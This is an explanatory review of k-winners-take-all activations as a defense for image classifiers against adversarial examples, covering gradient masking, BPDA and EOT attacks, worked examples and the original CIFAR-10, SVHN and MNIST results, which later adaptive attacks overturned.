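# k-Winners-Take-All as an Adversarial Defense and How Adaptive Attacks Defeated It

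## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and gradient masking

k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) is an activation function, the operation that a neural network applies to the values in one layer before the next layer receives them. It keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed it as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Most attacks find those changes by following a gradient, and Xiao and colleagues expected the sudden jumps in a k-WTA network's output to leave attackers without a usable one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a k-WTA network that had also trained on adversarial examples still got 50.7% of the test images right under the strongest attack they tried.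 One with ordinary training got 13.1%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then designed an attack for this particular defense, and the two figures fell to 0.16% and 0%. Both teams allowed the same amount of change to the images. Only the attack was better, and that makes the case useful to anyone who reads robustness claims: the reported figure depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the network, and a weak attack produces the same high number as a strong network.

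### The threat model

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, either no experiment can contradict the claim or a trivial experiment can contradict it.

In the k-WTA tests the attacker wants any wrong answer. Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$. A changed image $x'$ is an adversarial example if $f(x') \neq y$ and

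$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the left-hand side is the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit $\epsilon$ is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may move up or down by at most 8 levels, or about 0.031 once the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An image has 3,072 of these values (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), and the attacker may move all of them at once.

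The per-pixel limit approximates the requirement that a person would still see the same thing in the image. At a limit of 0.2, most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognizable, and at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a plain gray square, so no classifier could do better than guessing. Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited, but argue that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

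Xiao and colleagues claimed robustness against white-box attackers, who know the network's architecture, its weights and every detail of the defense. It is reasonable to assume attackers know this much. Security engineers have long assumed that the workings of a system will leak, and a defense that works only while nobody understands it offers little protection.

A network's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted change, but nobody can try every combination of 3,072 adjustable values, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

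### Following the gradient

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image, one small step at a time:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

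Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. $B$ is the set of images within $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ clips any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. The attack starts from a random point in $B$ and runs for a fixed number of steps.

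In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used steps of 2 pixel levels on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels from the original value. A pixel value that starts at its original level can therefore reach the limit in four steps if its gradient keeps the same sign. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

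PGD moves a finite distance using the gradient computed at $x_i$, so it works only if that gradient stays fairly accurate over the length of the step. This seems to hold for ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their networks' outputs changed continuously with the input, and much of the k-WTA dispute is about how far the conjecture applies to a network whose output jumps.

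The same paper put adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples generated against it along the way, into the form that later work adopted:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$, from the set of permitted changes $\mathcal{S}$, that most increases the loss on image $x$ for the current weights $\theta$. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so in practice training uses PGD to approximate it for each batch of images. On CIFAR-10, this gave 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

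Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step method instead, with large perturbation limits, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that method produces and showed no robustness against PGD. A defense that degrades the gradient therefore weakens its own adversarial training, which uses the same gradient to generate examples.

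### Attacks that do without the gradient

Black-box attackers cannot look inside the network. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts their methods by what each one needs instead.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network on the same task as the target, runs a gradient attack on the substitute, and submits the resulting examples to the target. These examples often fool the target too. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute using only the labels that a network hosted by the company MetaMind returned for their queries. The hosted network misclassified 84.24% of the examples they built on the substitute.

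Score-based attacks query the target model directly and read its class probabilities. The attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by making small changes to the input and measuring how the probabilities change. *ZOO* (Chen et al., 2017) used this method to get results comparable to those of a leading white-box attack.

Decision-based attacks need only the final label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves toward the original. Each step first moves sideways at a constant distance from the original and then slightly inward, and the attacker keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. The attack follows the border between right and wrong answers until it can get no closer to the original. It takes far more queries than a gradient attack, but the final changes to the image can be just as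 small. On CIFAR-10 the median squared size of its changes was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, against 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for two well-known gradient attacks.

A white-box attacker is free to use any of these methods as well.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues coined the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a network without useful gradients. They objected that the sensitive directions remain and an attacker can find them by other means. They demonstrated this on defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the network's response around the training images. The one-step gradient attack failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network, but it succeeded when they ran it on an undistilled substitute and transferred the resulting adversarial examples.

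Tramèr and colleagues give the simpler example of rounding any undefended classifier's output scores very finely. This hardly changes the classifier, but it turns each score into a step function whose gradient is zero on the steps and undefined at their edges, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

An invented example shows how little protection this gives. Suppose a score equals $3x$, rounded to the nearest 0.001, and the attacker's input is $x = 0.5$. The derivative there is zero, but the attacker can estimate the slope with a finite difference, which is the difference between the scores at two nearby points, one on either side of the input, divided by the distance between them. At 0.49 and 0.51 the scores are 1.470 and 1.530, and 0.06 divided by 0.02 gives 3, the true slope. At 0.4999 and 0.5001 both scores round to 1.500 and the estimate is zero again, so the points must be far enough apart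 to span many rounding steps.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) distinguishes robustness from gradient masking geometrically. In a robust network, the decision boundary lies farther from the image. Gradient masking changes only the gradient's direction and leaves the boundary where it was. Both kinds of network can have the same high accuracy under PGD.

Engineers routinely apply this kind of rounding, called quantization, to fit networks onto small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the rounding can make heavily quantized models look resistant to attack, and that attackers get around it by building their adversarial examples on a full-precision copy.

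An earlier defense also involved activation functions. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, pushed a network's activations into their saturated range, where the output barely responds to the input, and gradient attacks stopped working. Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, traced the attacks' failure to limited numerical precision. The nonzero gradients were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, small enough for rounding error to swamp them. Stabilizing the gradient estimate in a simple way made the attacks work again.

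### The 2018 study

Xiao and colleagues had to answer *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defenses newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, leaving it at 55%. The two that did not rely on masking were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a close relative with a weaker claim.

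Some of the seven defenses used operations with no usable derivative, so the study introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack them. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass to get the network's output and a backward pass to work out how that output depends on the input. If layer $f^i$ has no usable derivative, the attacker finds a smooth function $g$ with $g(x) \approx f^i(x)$, runs the forward pass with $f^i$, and substitutes $g$ only on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using $g$ on both passes works much worse, and it did not work at all on one of the defenses.

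Thermometer encoding, a defense that BPDA defeated, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually leave its code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to replace each hard step with a ramp on the backward pass, which cut accuracy at the 0.031 limit from the originally reported 50% to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. This is probably because the training used a weak attack and so included no strong adversarial examples.

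Other defenses were random, so that the gradient differed each time the attacker computed it. The remedy here was Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which follows the average:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{g_1(x) + g_2(x) + \dots + g_n(x)}{n}$$

Each $g_j(x)$ is the gradient at $x$ under a fresh draw of the defense's randomness. With enough draws, $\bar{g}(x)$ comes close to the gradient of the network's average output, which doesn't depend on any particular draw. Stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen values in each layer to zero, fell to 0% accuracy when attackers averaged ten gradients per step. The original evaluation used only a single gradient step.

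Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack that does worse has probably got stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** Extra knowledge should never hurt. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% under its authors' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another network.
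- **Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success.** If the attacker may change the image into anything, accuracy has to reach zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an iterative attack with the full range of 255 levels at its disposal that still left one network at 16%.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** The study suggests trying 100,000 random points or more within the limit.
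- **A larger limit does not bring more success.**

According to the study, these symptoms may not cover every case, but their absence can still be fairly reassuring. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) compared PGD with a score-based attack called SPSA. On adversarially trained networks, the two attacks found similarly damaging changes for almost every image. On several other defenses that had looked robust, stronger attacks brought accuracy close to zero. Researchers still use the comparison. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found SPSA weaker than PGD, as it should be, on all but one family of models it tested.

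Gradient masking remains a problem even though its symptoms are known. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists it among the most common reasons why defenses that look effective are later broken, and says two existing tests would have exposed it in that defense. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), researchers defending against training-data reconstruction have recreated the same problem by testing with fixed attacks. Some evaluations have improved. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes a partly discrete network, acknowledges that the network obfuscates gradients, and therefore tests it through smooth substitutes and with a gradient-free attack.

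Xiao and colleagues wrote their proposal partly as a reply to the 2018 study. They accepted that averaging defeats randomness and that BPDA defeats input discretization, but argued that k-WTA makes the gradient undefined, whereas earlier defenses had only hidden it. They knew of no smooth approximation to k-WTA, and expected the errors of any such approximation to accumulate across layers until the estimated gradient was useless. They said they aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated", so the defense would work only as long as nobody found a way to search for them.

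## How a k-winners-take-all network is built and why it was expected to resist attack

A k-WTA network is an ordinary network with a different activation function. Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with k-WTA throughout the network and kept the convolutions, normalization layers and training algorithm the same.

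### The activation function

Suppose a layer produces a vector $\mathbf{y}$ of $N$ values. The k-WTA function $\phi_k$ turns the $j$-th of them into

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = y_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,j \in \mathcal{A}(\mathbf{y})\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{y})$, the activation pattern, is the set of positions that hold the k largest values, and the factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for those positions and 0 for the rest. If several values tie for the last of the k places, the network keeps those with lower indices. The selected values pass through unchanged, whereas winner-take-all networks from the 1980s, inspired by biological neurons, output only ones and zeros.

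Xiao and colleagues scale k with layer size, so that it doesn't keep most of a small layer and almost nothing of a large one. They choose a sparsity ratio γ between 0 and 1 and set $k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$, where N is the layer's size. They use the same γ in every layer because they found no clear gain from varying it.

In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a block of $C$ channels, each a grid of $H$ by $W$ values. k-WTA worked best when it picked winners from the whole block, treated as a single vector of $C \cdot H \cdot W$ values, rather than from each channel separately. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 has 65,536 values, and at γ = 0.1 it keeps the 6,553 largest. A ReLU unit is active whenever its own value is positive, but a k-WTA unit's activity depends on how its value ranks against the other 65,535, so changing pixels in one corner of the image can switch off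 a unit that responds to the opposite corner.

The extra computation is small. Finding the k-th largest of $N$ values doesn't require a full sort and takes time proportional to $N$, as does applying ReLU.

### Training with few active units

Xiao and colleagues trained both their k-WTA and ReLU networks with stochastic gradient descent. The k-WTA networks converged slowly when γ was 0.2 or less. At γ = 0.1, each image uses only a tenth of the units in a layer, effectively a much smaller network, and different images use different sets of units.

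Xiao and colleagues therefore trained at γ = 0.2 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), then lowered γ by 0.005 every two epochs until it reached 0.1. They used this schedule, which took 90 epochs against 80 for the ReLU networks, only for networks without adversarial training. Networks whose γ was lowered gradually to a small value had higher clean and robust accuracy than networks trained at that value from the start.

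### One jump, worked by hand

The defense depends on what happens when two units change places in the ranking. Take k = 2 and an invented layer with the four values (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50), which feeds a single output through the weights (1, 4, −4, 0). Units 1 and 2 have the largest values, so the output is

$$1 \times 3.00 + 4 \times 2.01 = 11.04.$$

Now swap the values of units 2 and 3, which changes each of them by 0.01. Unit 3 is active in place of unit 2, and the output becomes

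$$1 \times 3.00 + (-4) \times 2.01 = -5.04.$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, takes account only of the units that are active at the time. Before the swap, the gradient of the output with respect to the four values is (1, 4, 0, 0). The zero in third place means that unit 3 appears to have no influence, although a change of just over 0.01 in its value would move the output by 16. With ReLU all four units would be active, the gradient would be (1, 4, −4, 0), and it would predict the effect of the swap exactly:

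| Activation | Output before | Output after | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA, k = 2 | 11.04 | −5.04 | −0.04 | −16.08 |
| ReLU | 3.04 | 2.96 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Xiao and colleagues give a formula for the size of the jump. If the values in a layer change smoothly, unit $i$ can only give way to unit $j$ at a moment when both have the same value, $x^*$. Just before that moment the next layer receives $W_i x^*$, where $W_i$ stands for the weights leading out of unit $i$. Just after, it receives $W_j x^*$ instead. The jump is therefore

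$$(W_j - W_i)\,x^*.$$

In the example, the two values meet at 2.005, so the jump is (−4 − 4) × 2.005 = −16.04. The remaining −0.04 comes from smooth changes on either side of the crossing, as unit 2 falls from 2.01 to 2.005 before it and unit 3 rises from 2.005 to 2.01 after it.

The gradient before the swap contains $W_i$ but not $W_j$, so it doesn't indicate where the output will jump. An attacker who wants to lower the output would follow the gradient and lower unit 2. When unit 2 reaches 1.99, unit 3 replaces it, and the output happens to fall to −5.00. If the weight on unit 3 had been +12, the gradient would have been the same, but the same step would have raised the output to 27.00.

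Both ReLU and k-WTA networks are linear functions of their input as long as every layer's activation pattern stays the same, and inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines the boundaries between these regions as the points where the gradient is discontinuous. A ReLU network's output is still continuous there because a ReLU unit switches on at a value of zero and at first contributes nothing. A k-WTA unit switches on at $x^*$, which is usually well above zero when γ is small, so its output jumps. The jump can then reorder many values at once in the next layer and cause more swaps in later layers.

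### How close together the jumps lie

Rare jumps would hardly trouble an attacker, so Xiao and colleagues use their Theorem 1 to argue that jumps are everywhere. The theorem is about a single untrained layer that computes $Wx + b$, with $m$ inputs and $l$ units. The entries of $W$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance $1/l$, and $b$ is zero. The proof also requires γ < 0.48, which in a wide layer keeps the k-th largest value above zero.

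Since $b$ is zero, multiplying an image by a positive constant multiplies every unit's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking as it was. Only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the image matters, so write the changed input as $x' = c\,(x + \Delta x)$, with $c$ positive and $\Delta x$ perpendicular to $x$. Choose a threshold β between 0 and 1. If the layer is wide enough that

$$l \ge C \cdot \frac{m}{\gamma\beta} \cdot \log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

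for some sufficiently large constant $C$, then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$,

$$\mathcal{A}(Wx) \neq \mathcal{A}(Wx') \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \frac{\|\Delta x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} \ge \beta,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is again the activation pattern. (The probability assumes a bound on the size of the weights, which itself holds with probability 0.99.) In words, every change of direction beyond a certain size alters the set of winners, and the wider the layer, the smaller that size. Xiao and colleagues note a similar trend in ReLU networks, citing *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which counts linear regions to measure how complicated a function a network can compute.

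For real images, the theorem requires a very large layer. A CIFAR-10 image has $m$ = 3,072 values. If these are typically about 0.5 and the attacker changes each by 8/255, the ratio to compare with β is about (0.031/0.5)², or 0.004. At γ = 0.1, the right-hand side of the condition is then over 120 million units before multiplying by the unknown $C$, compared with 65,536 units in the layer from the earlier example.

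Most of that demand comes from requiring the pattern to change for every $x'$ at once. For a single $x'$ picked in advance, a lemma in the same proof shows that the chance of an unchanged pattern shrinks exponentially with $\beta\gamma l$, with no dependence on $m$. In the example layer, $\beta\gamma l$ is about 26. The constants are still unknown, but a typical change of this size could plausibly alter the pattern in a layer used in practice.

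Later measurements support Xiao and colleagues' claim that the discontinuities are dense, although their theorem doesn't establish it for networks of ordinary size. Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a random direction and plotted the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest. Over a change of only 0.1% in the input, the lead stayed roughly constant for short stretches and jumped between them.

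The choice of γ affects the jumps in two opposite ways. With a smaller γ, fewer units survive, so the k-th largest value is larger and so is each jump. But the k-th largest value then lies further out in the tail, where values are sparser, and an input has to move further before two of them cross. If the 65,536 values in the example layer followed a normal distribution with mean zero, the figures would be roughly these, in standard deviations:

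| γ | k | Value at which units swap ($x^*$) | Typical gap between the k-th value and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13,107 | 0.84 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 6,553 | 1.28 | 0.00009 |
| 0.01 | 655 | 2.33 | 0.0006 |

Theorem 1 shows the same trade-off. Its condition depends on γ and β only through their product, so in a layer of fixed width, halving γ doubles the β for which the theorem holds. According to Xiao and colleagues, fewer boundaries expose more of the gradient to the attacker.

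They found that accuracy under PGD rose as γ fell to about 0.1 and dropped after that, and took the peak as consistent with these two effects. This is weak evidence, because clean accuracy also dropped steeply below 0.1, and a network that misclassifies more unmodified images will generally misclassify more modified ones too. The peak could well appear even if the spacing of the boundaries made no difference.

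### Why the jumps do not stop training

Training follows a gradient as well, with respect to the weights instead of the image, and the output of a k-WTA network also jumps when the weights change. One would expect this to cause trouble. Xiao and colleagues report that it didn't, and offer Theorem 2 as part of the explanation. It again assumes one layer with random Gaussian weights. Take $n$ data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, no two of which point in the same direction. If the layer is sufficiently wide, then with high probability

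$$\mathcal{A}(Wx_i) \cap \mathcal{A}(Wx_j) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } i \neq j,$$

so that no two data points share an active unit. The next layer can then fit any set of target values. For each data point, pick one unit from its activation pattern and set that unit's outgoing weight to the target divided by the unit's value. Set all other weights to zero. Adjusting the weight for one point has no effect on the others.

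The formal version holds k fixed while the layer grows, so γ shrinks toward zero. Real k-WTA networks hold γ fixed, which makes complete separation impossible for more than a handful of points. At γ = 0.1, each pattern takes up a tenth of the layer, so at most ten patterns can avoid overlapping, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Even two unrelated patterns would share about a tenth of their winners at this γ. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the patterns are weakly correlated rather than separate. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

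The other part of the explanation is more convincing. The training loss is a sum over many images, and a small change to the weights alters the activation patterns of only a few of them at a time, so the jumps in those images' losses largely disappear in the total. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss against changes in the weights during training, the curve was mostly smooth. An attacker can also smooth the loss by averaging it over many slightly perturbed copies of one image.

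Theorem 2 also implies a problem for the defense. It applies to any points that differ in direction, including an image and a slightly altered copy. In a wide enough layer, the two would share no active units. The weights that training had fitted to the image would then have no effect on the network's output for the copy, so there would be no reason to expect the right label. Real k-WTA networks classify new images well, so they must be far from this limit, but the mechanism that is supposed to make training easy would make the network fragile if taken further.

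### The argument against BPDA

The obvious attack to try was BPDA, which replaces a hard-to-differentiate layer with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. Xiao and colleagues knew of no such substitute for k-WTA. They argued that an attacker who found one would have to use it in every layer, and that the errors would accumulate and defeat any attack based on estimating the gradient.

Smooth versions of the top-k operation do exist. Wijk (2026), in *Differentiable Top-k*, describes one that is differentiable in both the input values and k. A simple version for the worked example multiplies each value $x_i$ by a gate between 0 and 1,

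$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - \tau)/t}},$$

and chooses the threshold τ so that the gates add up to k. The constant $t$ sets how gradual the transition is. With $t$ = 0.1, units 2 and 3 get gates of about 0.51 and 0.49, and the gradient changes from (1, 4, 0, 0) to roughly (1, 22, −22, 0). An attacker who wants to lower the output would now lower unit 2 and raise unit 3, which is the swap that takes it to −5.04. If the weight on unit 3 were +12, the gradient would be roughly (1, −18, 26, 0), and the attacker would know to avoid the swap. The substitute restores the information about $W_j$ that the ordinary gradient lacks.

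A cruder substitute lets the gradient through more units than the forward pass keeps. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) tried this on its own defense, which keeps the $T$ largest coefficients in each patch of an image and discards the rest. The backward pass let the gradient through the top $2T$. With $T$ = 1 this weakened the attack, and accuracy under it rose from 44.79% to 48.26%. With $T$ = 2 accuracy barely moved, from 47.89% to 47.81%. Restarting the attack 100 times instead of 10 lowered accuracy by about ten points in both cases. A substitute for top-k is therefore easy to write but won't necessarily improve an attack, though this defense applied the operation at only one stage.

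The claim about accumulating errors is harder to judge. BPDA runs the real network on the forward pass, so the values in each layer are exact. Errors enter only through the derivatives, which the backward pass multiplies together layer by layer, so the errors could become large in a deep network. But an attack that takes many steps can still work with a poor gradient if it tends to point in a useful direction. Xiao and colleagues reported no BPDA attack that would settle the matter, and Tramèr and colleagues left finding a workable smooth approximation as an exercise for the reader.

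Errors accumulate across layers only if the attacker approximates the layers. An attacker can instead estimate the gradient by measuring how the real network's output changes between nearby inputs, without approximating any layer. So it doesn't follow that every attack based on estimating the gradient must fail.

### From a useless gradient to a robust network

The gradient that Xiao and colleagues called undefined is undefined only on the boundaries between linear regions, and an input almost never lies exactly on one. Within a region, backpropagation returns the correct gradient. This gradient is hard for an attacker to use because the region is tiny and a normal PGD step lands far outside it. In practice, this effect is much like the gradient masking that Xiao and colleagues wanted to distinguish their method from.

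Theorem 1 also concerns activation patterns, and we can infer little about the label from a change in pattern. Two patterns count as different even if only one unit out of 6,553 changes, which may have no visible effect on the output. A large jump in the output can cause a wrong answer as easily as prevent one. If the output in the worked example were the score for the correct class, the fall from 11.04 to −5.04 could cause the misclassification the attacker wants. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the fluctuations might create adversarial examples even where the original network would have been correct and confident.

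Neither theorem puts a lower bound on the distance from an image to the nearest wrong label. A useless gradient makes a network robust only if an attacker without a good gradient has no good alternative. Xiao and colleagues held something like this view, describing attacks that repeatedly query the network as less effective than white-box gradient attacks. That is often true of ordinary networks, whose gradients are informative, but it is not a reliable assumption for a network designed to make the gradient uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues identified it as the paper's hidden assumption.

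For the defense to work against other kinds of search, the output must have no useful trend over distances longer than a single linear region. There is good reason to think it has one. When Xiao and colleagues fitted a k-WTA network to points on a smooth one-dimensional curve, the result was many disconnected pieces, but those pieces had to follow the curve overall to fit the points. Likewise, an image classifier that labels new images correctly must respond to broad features of the image, and not only to which units are active. Only experiments can show whether an attacker can follow such a trend to a wrong label while changing each pixel by at most 8 levels.

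## What the original experiments measured

Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA by training networks that differed only in their activation function and running the same attacks on each. Their paper was accepted at ICLR 2020. An earlier version, *Resisting Adversarial Attacks by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019), used somewhat different networks and attack settings, and a few of its results affect how to read the published ones.

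### Networks, training methods and attacks

Xiao and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each value by up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, 0.047 on SVHN and 0.3 on MNIST. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so they stay legible under much larger changes than photographs do.

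The original experiments used four training methods for each kind of network. The first was ordinary training, and the second was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with 8 PGD steps per image. The third, TRADES, adds a penalty to the usual loss when the network's output for an image differs from its output for a perturbed copy. The fourth, free adversarial training, saves time by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

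The four white-box attacks came from Foolbox, a public attack library. PGD took 40 steps of 0.003 from a random starting point. The momentum iterative method (MIM), which resembles PGD but follows a running average of past gradients, took 20 steps of the same size.

The other two attacks search for the smallest change to an image that causes a mistake. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimizes a weighted sum of the size of the change and a term that falls as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. It also searches for the best weighting, which Xiao and colleagues limited to 5 tries of up to 20 iterations each. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step that would reach a wrong label under that approximation, and repeats, up to 20 times in these experiments. All four attacks rely on the gradient, which k-WTA was designed to disrupt.

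A fifth attack transferred PGD examples from VGG-19, an older architecture whose adversarial examples tend to fool other networks. Xiao and colleagues reported the lowest robust accuracy that any of the five attacks produced.

### Results on CIFAR-10

These are the figures for ReLU and for k-WTA with γ = 0.1:

| Training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, robust | k-WTA, clean | k-WTA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
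| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Free adversarial | 82.6% | 41.6% | 78.4% | 49.1% |

k-WTA added 13.1 points of robust accuracy with ordinary training and between 5 and 8 points with the other methods, and it cost 3 to 5 points of clean accuracy. At γ = 0.2 both the gain and the cost were smaller. With adversarial training, for example, clean accuracy was 81.4% and robust accuracy 47.4%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that switching to k-WTA improves white-box robustness whatever the training method.

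"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" reports one accuracy figure per network, without error bars, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. If the attacks were run on all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the sampling error on each figure is only about half a percentage point, which is too small to explain the gaps between networks.

The results for individual attacks are less uniform. For the adversarially trained networks they were:

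| Attack | ReLU | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.3% | 51.4% |
| MIM | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| C&W | 43.6% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | 70.4% |
| Transfer from VGG-19 | 71.0% | 73.4% |

Measured accuracy under the four white-box attacks varied by about 3 points on the ReLU network and almost 20 points on the k-WTA network. C&W was the strongest attack on the ReLU network but far weaker than PGD on the k-WTA network. Switching among these attacks changed the k-WTA network's measured accuracy much more than switching activation functions changed the headline figure.

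Under the transfer attack, k-WTA had a large advantage only with ordinary training, where it kept 62.6% accuracy, compared with 18.9% for ReLU. With free adversarial training, it was slightly behind ReLU, at 72.3% compared with 73.4%. Xiao and colleagues didn't think this mattered much, since they expected white-box attacks to determine the worst case.

### Other datasets and architectures

The gains on SVHN were mostly larger. Adversarial training gave 42.7% robust accuracy with ReLU and 56.9% with k-WTA, and TRADES gave 47.4% and 58.3%. With ordinary training, k-WTA kept 10.2% and ReLU nothing. (In two rows of the published results, one for each dataset, the worst-case figure is slightly higher than the lowest accuracy in the row. The largest such difference is 0.9 points, on a ReLU network.)

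The most striking result was on MNIST. Without adversarial training, the k-WTA network kept 62.2% accuracy under a PGD attack with 20 steps and step size 0.03, while the ReLU network fell to 0%. With adversarial training, the ReLU network already reached 95.0%, which left little room for improvement, and the k-WTA network reached 96.4%.

On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues also tested DenseNet-121, a deeper network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and a Wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer. With ordinary training and γ = 0.1, the k-WTA versions had 12.3% and 18.3% accuracy under the strongest of the four white-box attacks, while the ReLU versions had 0%.

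They included local winner-take-all (LWTA) in the same comparison. LWTA divides a layer into small groups and keeps the largest value in each, so at γ = 0.1 a unit competes with nine others instead of tens of thousands. Its output jumps too. The table shows the adversarially trained networks at γ = 0.1. Its last column divides robust by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that the attacks failed to change:

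| Network | Activation | Clean | Robust | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 52% |
| | LWTA | 71.4% | 46.6% | 65% |
| | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 64% |
| DenseNet-121 | ReLU | 84.2% | 46.3% | 55% |
| | LWTA | 74.0% | 49.1% | 66% |
| | k-WTA | 81.6% | 52.4% | 64% |
| Wide ResNet | ReLU | 83.3% | 43.1% | 52% |
| | LWTA | 74.2% | 47.5% | 64% |
| | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.4% | 64% |

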